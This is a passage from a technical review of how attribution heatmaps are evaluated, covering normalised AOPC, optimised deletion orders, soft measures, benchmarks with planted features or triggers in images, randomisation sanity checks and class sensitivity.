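$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$
$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

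A term with ∨ ("or") counts if at least one of its two inputs is present, and a term with ∧ ("and") counts only if both are. Every model scores 1 with all inputs present and 0 with none. Edin and colleagues leave out the zero term and divide by four, the number of deletions, which makes their areas 25% larger than Samek and colleagues' formula gives. The table also gives the expected value for a random order, calculated from the expression above.

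| Model | Lowest possible | Random order | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, evidence spread out | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, evidence concentrated | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The weights are the correct attributions for both linear models, yet they score 0.75 on $f_1$ and 0.90 on $f_2$. The second score is higher because $f_2$ depends mostly on one input, so its output drops sharply at the first deletion. The last two rows show a more extreme case, in which the worst possible order on the AND model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible order on the OR model.

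The OR model is small enough to work through by hand. Deleting $x_1$ matters only if $x_2$ has already gone, and then it costs 0.7. That happens in half of all orders, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.35. The four values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. These are the drops when we follow that ranking in each direction, together with the order that keeps the score up longest:

| Order | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted | Area |
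|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, MoRF: $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Shapley, LeRF: $x_4, x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lowest possible: $x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.325 |

With the most relevant inputs deleted first, the Shapley values reach the highest possible area. With the least relevant deleted first, a lower area is better, and the Shapley values get 0.40 when 0.325 is possible. Deleting one input from each pair would keep the score up because the remaining partner can compensate. But the Shapley ranking puts the two weaker inputs, which are partners, at the bottom, so the tester deletes both first.

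No other heatmap avoids this, because a ranking reaches 0.60 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ come at the top, and its reverse must then delete $x_3$ and $x_4$ together. The AND model has the same Shapley values but the opposite problem. Its ranking reaches the LeRF limit of 0.65 but scores 0.85 in the MoRF direction, where 0.925 is possible. So the two directions can conflict partly because of the network's logic, even when the attribution values are exact.

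### Normalised AOPC

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to measure where a score falls between the limits for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The paper's formula has the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. This must be a misprint, since the paper's pseudocode subtracts the lower limit.

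With normalisation, the correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1 in the MoRF direction and 0 in the LeRF direction, as they should. The correction is less complete when inputs interact. The Shapley values for the OR model also score 1 in the MoRF direction, but in the LeRF direction they score (0.40 − 0.325) / 0.275 = 0.27 instead of 0, which on its own could be mistaken for an error in the heatmap.

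Finding the limits is the expensive part. Edin and colleagues' exact version tries every order, and twelve words have about 479 million. (The search could be far cheaper, because the score at each step depends only on which words are missing. Twelve words have just 4,096 subsets, and running the model once on each would supply everything needed to find the best order.) For longer texts they use a *beam search*, which builds an order one deletion at a time:

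1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order kept so far by every feature not yet in it, and run the model on each result.
3. Add the new drop to the running total and keep only the $B$ orders with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until the orders include every feature. The best total gives the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to find the lower limit.

An ordinary AOPC needs $N$ runs of the model for $N$ features, while the beam search needs on the order of $BN^2$ runs. With $B=5$ and BERT (110 million parameters) on an A100 graphics processor, the search took about a minute for an input of 100 features and about ten minutes for an input of 512 tokens. The limits don't depend on the heatmap, so the same search can be used for every method being compared.

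To choose $B$, Edin and colleagues double it until the limits stop changing. A value of five was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news items, needed 1,000, although its texts are shorter than the Yelp reviews. They suspect that some words in AG-News affect the prediction only when several are deleted together. A narrow search can miss such effects. In the OR model, for example, the first deletion never lowers the output, so nothing leads a search that keeps only one order to start with $x_1$. If it starts with $x_3$, it will delete $x_4$ next and end at 0.40 instead of the true limit of 0.60. Too narrow a search underestimates the range, and a good heatmap could then score above 1.

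### How the limits vary between real models

Edin and colleagues compared eight heatmap methods on twelve publicly available language models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Each model had been trained on one of five datasets, three of which were for judging sentiment. The researchers replaced deleted words with a mask token where the model had one.

On Yelp reviews short enough for an exact search, the upper limit of the AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT.

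They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means that normalisation left the ranking unchanged.

| Longer texts from | Models, MoRF | Models, LeRF | Methods, MoRF | Methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
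| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful heatmaps, but the ranking of methods within a model mostly stayed the same. An exception was SNLI in the LeRF direction, where the ranking of models stayed the same and the ranking of methods changed.

Method rankings within a model are stable because normalisation subtracts the same number from every method's score on a given input and divides by the same number, so it can't change their order on that input. Rankings can change only when scores are averaged over inputs, because normalisation gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

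Most of the benchmarks described so far compared heatmap methods on one network at a time, so this criticism does not affect their rankings. It does apply to Samek and colleagues' finding that AOPC rose as they trained a network on CIFAR-10, because the limits may have risen too. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared AOPC across models, and they think those studies' conclusions may need re-examining.

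Large differences remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best heatmap method scored 0.75 (most relevant first) for a BERT trained on film reviews and 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that heatmap methods assume features act roughly independently, and that this assumption fits the RoBERTa model badly. They haven't tested the idea, but the toy models make it plausible.

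### Searching for the best order directly

The upper limit in normalised AOPC is the score of an actual deletion order, and any order can be drawn as a heatmap. The search that finds the limit is therefore also a heatmap method, and no other method can score higher on this measure unless the search misses the best order. Zhou and Shah, whose beam search Edin and colleagues adapted, ask why anyone who accepts the measure as a definition of quality would use a different method.

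They tried it on a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences, which average 19 words. The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Both are averaged over every number of words, so their comprehensiveness is the AOPC in MoRF order.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 orders kept | 0.740 | 0.020 |
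| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search still reached 0.717 when it kept one order instead of 100, and it took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. So speed is not a reason to prefer the usual methods over the search, at least for short texts.

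Zhou and Shah also point out that, conversely, any heatmap method can serve as a measure, for example by scoring other heatmaps on how close they are to its output. Everyone would reject that as circular, but some accepted measures come close to it. One is how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the decision. Another is the correlation between the heatmap values and the drops from deleting single words. The method in the fifth row, which deletes one word at a time, is by construction the best possible method on both.

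An image of 50,000 pixels has too many pixel orders to try them all. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead train a second network, using a method called Ra-NEM, to produce heatmaps with a large insertion area and a small deletion area. Each training step keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to keep the classifier's probability high. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. They trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others, scoring the heatmaps by the insertion area (using blur) minus the deletion area (using zeros).

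| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier trained method) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues don't count its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over integrated gradients on ViT as highly significant. Optimising the measure in training doesn't guarantee the best score on a new image, because the second network has to predict a good order without trying any deletions. Skipping those trials lets it process an image in about 0.004 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for RISE.

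### Whether an optimised order is an explanation

The main worry is that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). The search might find deletions that happen to disrupt the model but have little to do with how it normally makes decisions.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found few. The search's orders did best on a related measure that it had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the decision changes, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. They also shuffled the orders with random noise, reasoning that an order built on lucky combinations should score much worse when neighbouring words change places. The search's AOPC fell slightly faster than that of other methods but remained the highest even after heavy shuffling. When they planted words that determined the label, the search found them about as well as existing methods did.

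Møller and colleagues report a comparable result for the replacement rule. On ConvNeXt, a version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros and blur, while the version trained with all three rules scored 0.468. The method evidently learned something that carries over from one replacement rule to another.

Hase and colleagues, who also searched for the best words to keep or delete in the inputs to text classifiers, found evidence on the other side. Their best method, which starts from ten random selections and improves each by small changes, beat LIME by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness. But a much cruder search, which draws random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score, also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with the same limit of about 1,000 model runs.

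Hase and colleagues then repeated the searches on models trained with deletions. The comprehensiveness that random search could reach fell on every dataset in the main comparison, by up to 24 points. They conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when the altered inputs are unfamiliar, because more selections then push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Part of the score that a search reaches on an ordinary model therefore comes from the disturbance discussed earlier. They are comfortable optimising these measures only on models trained with deletions.

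The tests by Zhou and Shah don't rule this out, because their other measures also delete words from the input. An order that exploits the model's reaction to broken sentences could do well on all of them. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) are more sceptical about the whole field. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, they urge researchers to stop improving scores under unreliable evaluations and work on their flaws first.

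Møller and colleagues prove that the order that maximises the area gives the best selection of every size if the best selections are nested, so that the best three features include the best two. They admit that nesting is arguably unrealistic for many models, but reply that anyone who shows a single heatmap makes the same assumption, since otherwise each size would need its own map. That is a fair reply to rival methods, but the assumption can still be false. In the four-feature example by Shanklin and colleagues, deleting feature 1 does more damage than deleting any other single feature, yet the most damaging pair is features 3 and 4.

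An optimised order shows only which deletions, in which sequence, lower this score fastest under this replacement rule. Someone who wants to know that would do better to search for it directly than to use LIME or LRP. The order's high AOPC is not evidence of faithfulness in any wider sense, because the search would reach a high value on any network whose score can be sharply lowered by deletions. A high AOPC is more informative for a method that never uses the curve, because that method could have scored low. Choosing LRP's settings by pixel flipping makes its AOPC somewhat less informative, although searching over a few values of γ is a much weaker optimisation than searching over all orders.

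### Measures that use the heatmap's values

Both search methods produce only a ranking. Zhou and Shah consider this a limitation, since a ranking doesn't show whether one word matters slightly more than the next or ten times as much. *Soft* measures are meant to test the heatmap values as well. They scale each word's value to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. *Soft sufficiency* keeps each word with that probability and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. *Soft comprehensiveness* removes each word with that probability and measures how far the output moves. Higher scores are better for both.

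Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favors heatmaps with high values overall. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random values kept 80 words on average, while the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT kept 18 to 21. Random values had the second-highest soft sufficiency of eight methods, at 0.132 against 0.087 to 0.089 for those three, apparently because more of the review was kept.

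Their correction raises every value $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each heatmap so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. For example, two words with values 0.8 and 0.4 have an average of 0.6. With $\alpha = 2$ the values become 0.64 and 0.16, the average falls to 0.4, and the order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

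After the correction, random values fell to last place on soft sufficiency for the same model and reviews. The correction helped less with soft comprehensiveness, where random values still came fourth of nine methods, ahead of integrated gradients and the plain gradient. Huang and Chan's heatmap method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both main models, though its lead on Mistral-7B was only 0.520 to 0.517. However, they had chosen its number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures.

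The AOPC doesn't need this correction, because every method deletes the same number of regions at each step. On ordinary deletion and insertion tests, Grad-ELLM did less well, especially on insertion. Huang and Chan explain that its values are spread over many words, so a little noise can change their order.

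## Tests with a known answer: planted features and randomised networks

Researchers can also test heatmaps on cases where they know part of the right answer. One test uses images in which only certain regions can contain the evidence. Another replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful heatmap. Methods that do well on deletion tests pass some of these tests and fail others.

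### Questions about rendered objects

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about computer-rendered scenes. Each scene has three to ten simple shapes on a grey surface. If a question asks what material the small cyan sphere is made of, the heatmap should highlight that sphere, and a question about another object should move the highlight to that object. The benchmark has 39,761 questions of this kind, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

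*Mass accuracy* is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the target object. *Rank accuracy* takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object covers and counts the share that lie on it. These are the averages for correctly answered questions:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
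| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP came first, as it did in the 2015 AOPC experiment. Deconvolution came second in that experiment but did much worse than the gradient in this one. The ranking of LRP's rules also changed, and the epsilon rule did very poorly when applied to every layer. The best results came from combining the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0), which passes on only positive contributions, with a special rule for the input layer. Arras and colleagues ran no deletion test on this network, so the different network and images may explain some of these reversals.

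The scores show each method at its best, because the researchers chose its settings on the same questions they used for scoring. With a black reference image, for example, integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures. The researchers also tried ten ways of combining the colour channels, but all ten produce positive values, so the test can't show whether a heatmap identifies counter-evidence. For mass accuracy, squaring the values usually worked best, but squaring alone can raise the score. If a pixel on the target has a value of 3 and one outside has a value of 1, mass accuracy is 75% before squaring and 90% after.

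The network could also have used an object's shadow, which lies outside the marked area. To check this, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, where the evidence has to be on the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on these questions was 0.87, close to its overall score, so shadows probably mattered little.

### Planted triggers

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted a feature in photographs by stamping a small pattern on some training images and giving all of these images the same label, whatever they showed. The trained network assigned stamped photographs to that class but classified unstamped ones normally. This behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the stamp is its trigger. The researchers built 36 networks with backdoors and tested seven heatmap methods, but not LRP.

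They drew a box around the most highlighted area and measured its overlap with the stamp, where 1 is a perfect match. They then put the original pixels back inside the box and counted how often the prediction returned to the original class. This second measure is a deletion test with an almost ideal replacement rule.

The two measures can disagree. For a ResNet-50 with a 20 × 20 pixel stamp in the corner, Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.16, but restoring the pixels in its box recovered the original class every time. Guided backpropagation's overlap was 0.50, and it recovered the class in 67% of cases. Grad-CAM's box presumably covered the stamp and a large area around it. The AOPC avoids this problem by deleting the same number of regions for every method, but deletion scores can still disagree with a known location, as they did in the generated time series of Baer and colleagues.

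Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also restore clean pixels in stamped images. They argue that a good test should leave the network unchanged, use familiar images, have a verifiable answer and respond to differences between heatmaps. They judge that ordinary MoRF and LeRF tests meet only the first and last requirements.

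Even when we know where the evidence is, we don't know which parts of it the network uses. A network might react to just one corner of a stamp, and a heatmap that correctly marked this corner would get a low overlap score. The artificial data in ROAR had the opposite problem, because the fitted model also used features that contained no signal.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network instead of the images. They replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, recomputed the heatmap for the same image, and continued layer by layer down to the input. They also randomised single layers and trained networks on shuffled labels. A heatmap that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network has learned.

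Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed clearly when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed. With integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird, similar to what an edge detector produces, stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

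These results conflict with those of Arras and colleagues, who ranked Grad-CAM last and guided backpropagation among the better methods. They suspect that a randomised network is too far from the actual prediction to allow a precise comparison. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Adebayo and colleagues tested Gradient × Input, a close relative of LRP, but not LRP itself.

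### Why some LRP heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to LRP. In a second test, they left the network intact and compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. With the affected methods, the two were almost identical, as in one image's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

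| LRP rule | Dependence on the later layers |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | Almost none |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | Almost none |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = −4 | More on VGG-16, still weak on ResNet-50 |
| Proportional rule in the final dense layers, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers | Coarse brightness changes on VGG-16, little on ResNet-50 |
| Proportional rule everywhere (epsilon rule with ε = 0) | Clear dependence |

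The setting α = 2, β = −1 had done well in the 2015 AOPC experiment.

The cause is easiest to see when α = 1 and β = 0. LRP multiplies the relevance by one matrix per layer, and the entries of each matrix are the shares that neurons pass to their inputs:

$$R^{(1)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, R^{(n+1)}$$

Under this rule, no share is negative. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

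$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can start with all the relevance on the first neuron or all of it on the second, as if explaining two different classes.

| Layers passed | Start on first neuron | Start on second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

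Each layer replaces the relevance with a weighted average of the matrix's columns, so the two results move closer together. Here the gap shrinks by 70% per layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches the form $c\,\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The result always points in the direction $c$, and the class being explained affects only its scale, which disappears when the heatmap is normalised.

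Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If the columns are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the gap between them doubles at every layer. The proof does not cover α = 2, β = −1, which allows negative shares, but Sixt and colleagues found that its heatmaps still converged in experiments. They did not test the gamma rule. Its shares approach those of α = 1, β = 0 as γ grows, so we expect a large γ to cause the same problem. If so, researchers who choose γ by pixel flipping could raise the deletion score while making the heatmap less specific to the class.

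Arras and colleagues did not see this failure in their 12-layer network, even though their best LRP setting was one of the affected rules. Their network receives the question only after its convolutional layers, so a heatmap that didn't depend on the layers after that could not have moved from object to object as the question changed. Convergence must therefore have been incomplete, perhaps because convolutional layers mix only nearby positions. However, their test doesn't rule out insensitivity to the answer, because for a question about a sphere's colour, the evidence for "red" and the evidence against "blue" are on the same sphere.

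### What randomisation leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, compared the randomisation test with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. For the deletion test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients on deletion, but did worse on randomisation.

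They give two reasons for not ranking methods by randomisation. The first is that the test rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues measured how much two heatmaps, $A$ and $B$, resemble each other partly with structural similarity, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and they score very well on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

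The second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, random layers above them can't make it relevant. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, when random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, part of the output doesn't depend on the randomised weights. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same.

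Binder and colleagues still agree that random weights should change a heatmap somewhat, but they recommend using the test only to check for an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built from several objects, only one of which determined the label.

These are strong objections to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. They are weaker against the finding about classes, because Sixt and colleagues didn't randomise the network for that comparison. Even if two classes share a lot of evidence, that doesn't explain why their heatmaps should be almost identical. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that such heatmaps represent the input information used in the decision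 and don't score the inputs. This would make them useful for finding which information the network uses, but less useful for explaining its choice of class.

### Why this class and not another

A heatmap can score very well on a deletion test without explaining why the network chose one class over another. Suppose a network recognises two bird species by adding up evidence from three parts, and deleting a part removes its contribution.

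| Part | Logit for species A | Logit for species B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tail | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Beak | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The network chooses A because of the beak. But if we track A's logit, deleting the wings, then the tail, then the beak gives the highest AOPC, 5.0. Deleting the beak first and then the wings and tail gives only 4.25. A heatmap that ranks the parts in the order wings, tail, beak also gets the highest possible AOPC for B's logit.

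Tracking the difference between the two logits reverses the result, with an AOPC of 1.5 for the order that starts with the beak and 0.5 for the other. If these were the only two classes, tracking the probability would also favour starting with the beak, because the probability would depend only on this difference. With many classes, though, a fall in the probability doesn't show which other class the deleted region helped to rule out.

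Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured deletion and class sensitivity on the same networks. They rendered cartoon birds of 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They also randomly removed parts from birds in half of the training images, so a bird without a beak was familiar to the network. The table gives three of their measures for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

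- *Deletion check* is how often the predicted class changes after they remove every part that the heatmap marks as important.
- *Single deletion* is how well the heatmap's ranking matches the drops from removing each part alone, where 0.5 means no relation.
- *Target sensitivity* uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird. It measures how often the heatmap for each species favours that species' parts, and guessing would score 0.5.

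| Heatmap | Deletion check | Single deletion | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, size only | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| LRP, version for transformers | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout | 0.82 | 0.76 | none |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

LRP did well on all three measures, but the study included only one version of it, which Sixt and colleagues had not tested. Ignoring the signs of integrated gradients raised the method's score on the deletion check from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowered its target sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.74. Attention rollout scored higher than LRP on single deletion, even though it gives the same heatmap for every class.

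The deletion check alone would give a high score to a heatmap that marked every part, so Hesse and colleagues chose the cut-off for "important" by balancing that score against a penalty for marking irrelevant parts. They acknowledge that single deletion treats the parts as if the network processed them separately.

Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic textures and backgrounds, which hardly changed the results because the networks learned to ignore them. In photographs, though, the background often helps to identify the object, so they recommend testing heatmaps on natural images as well.
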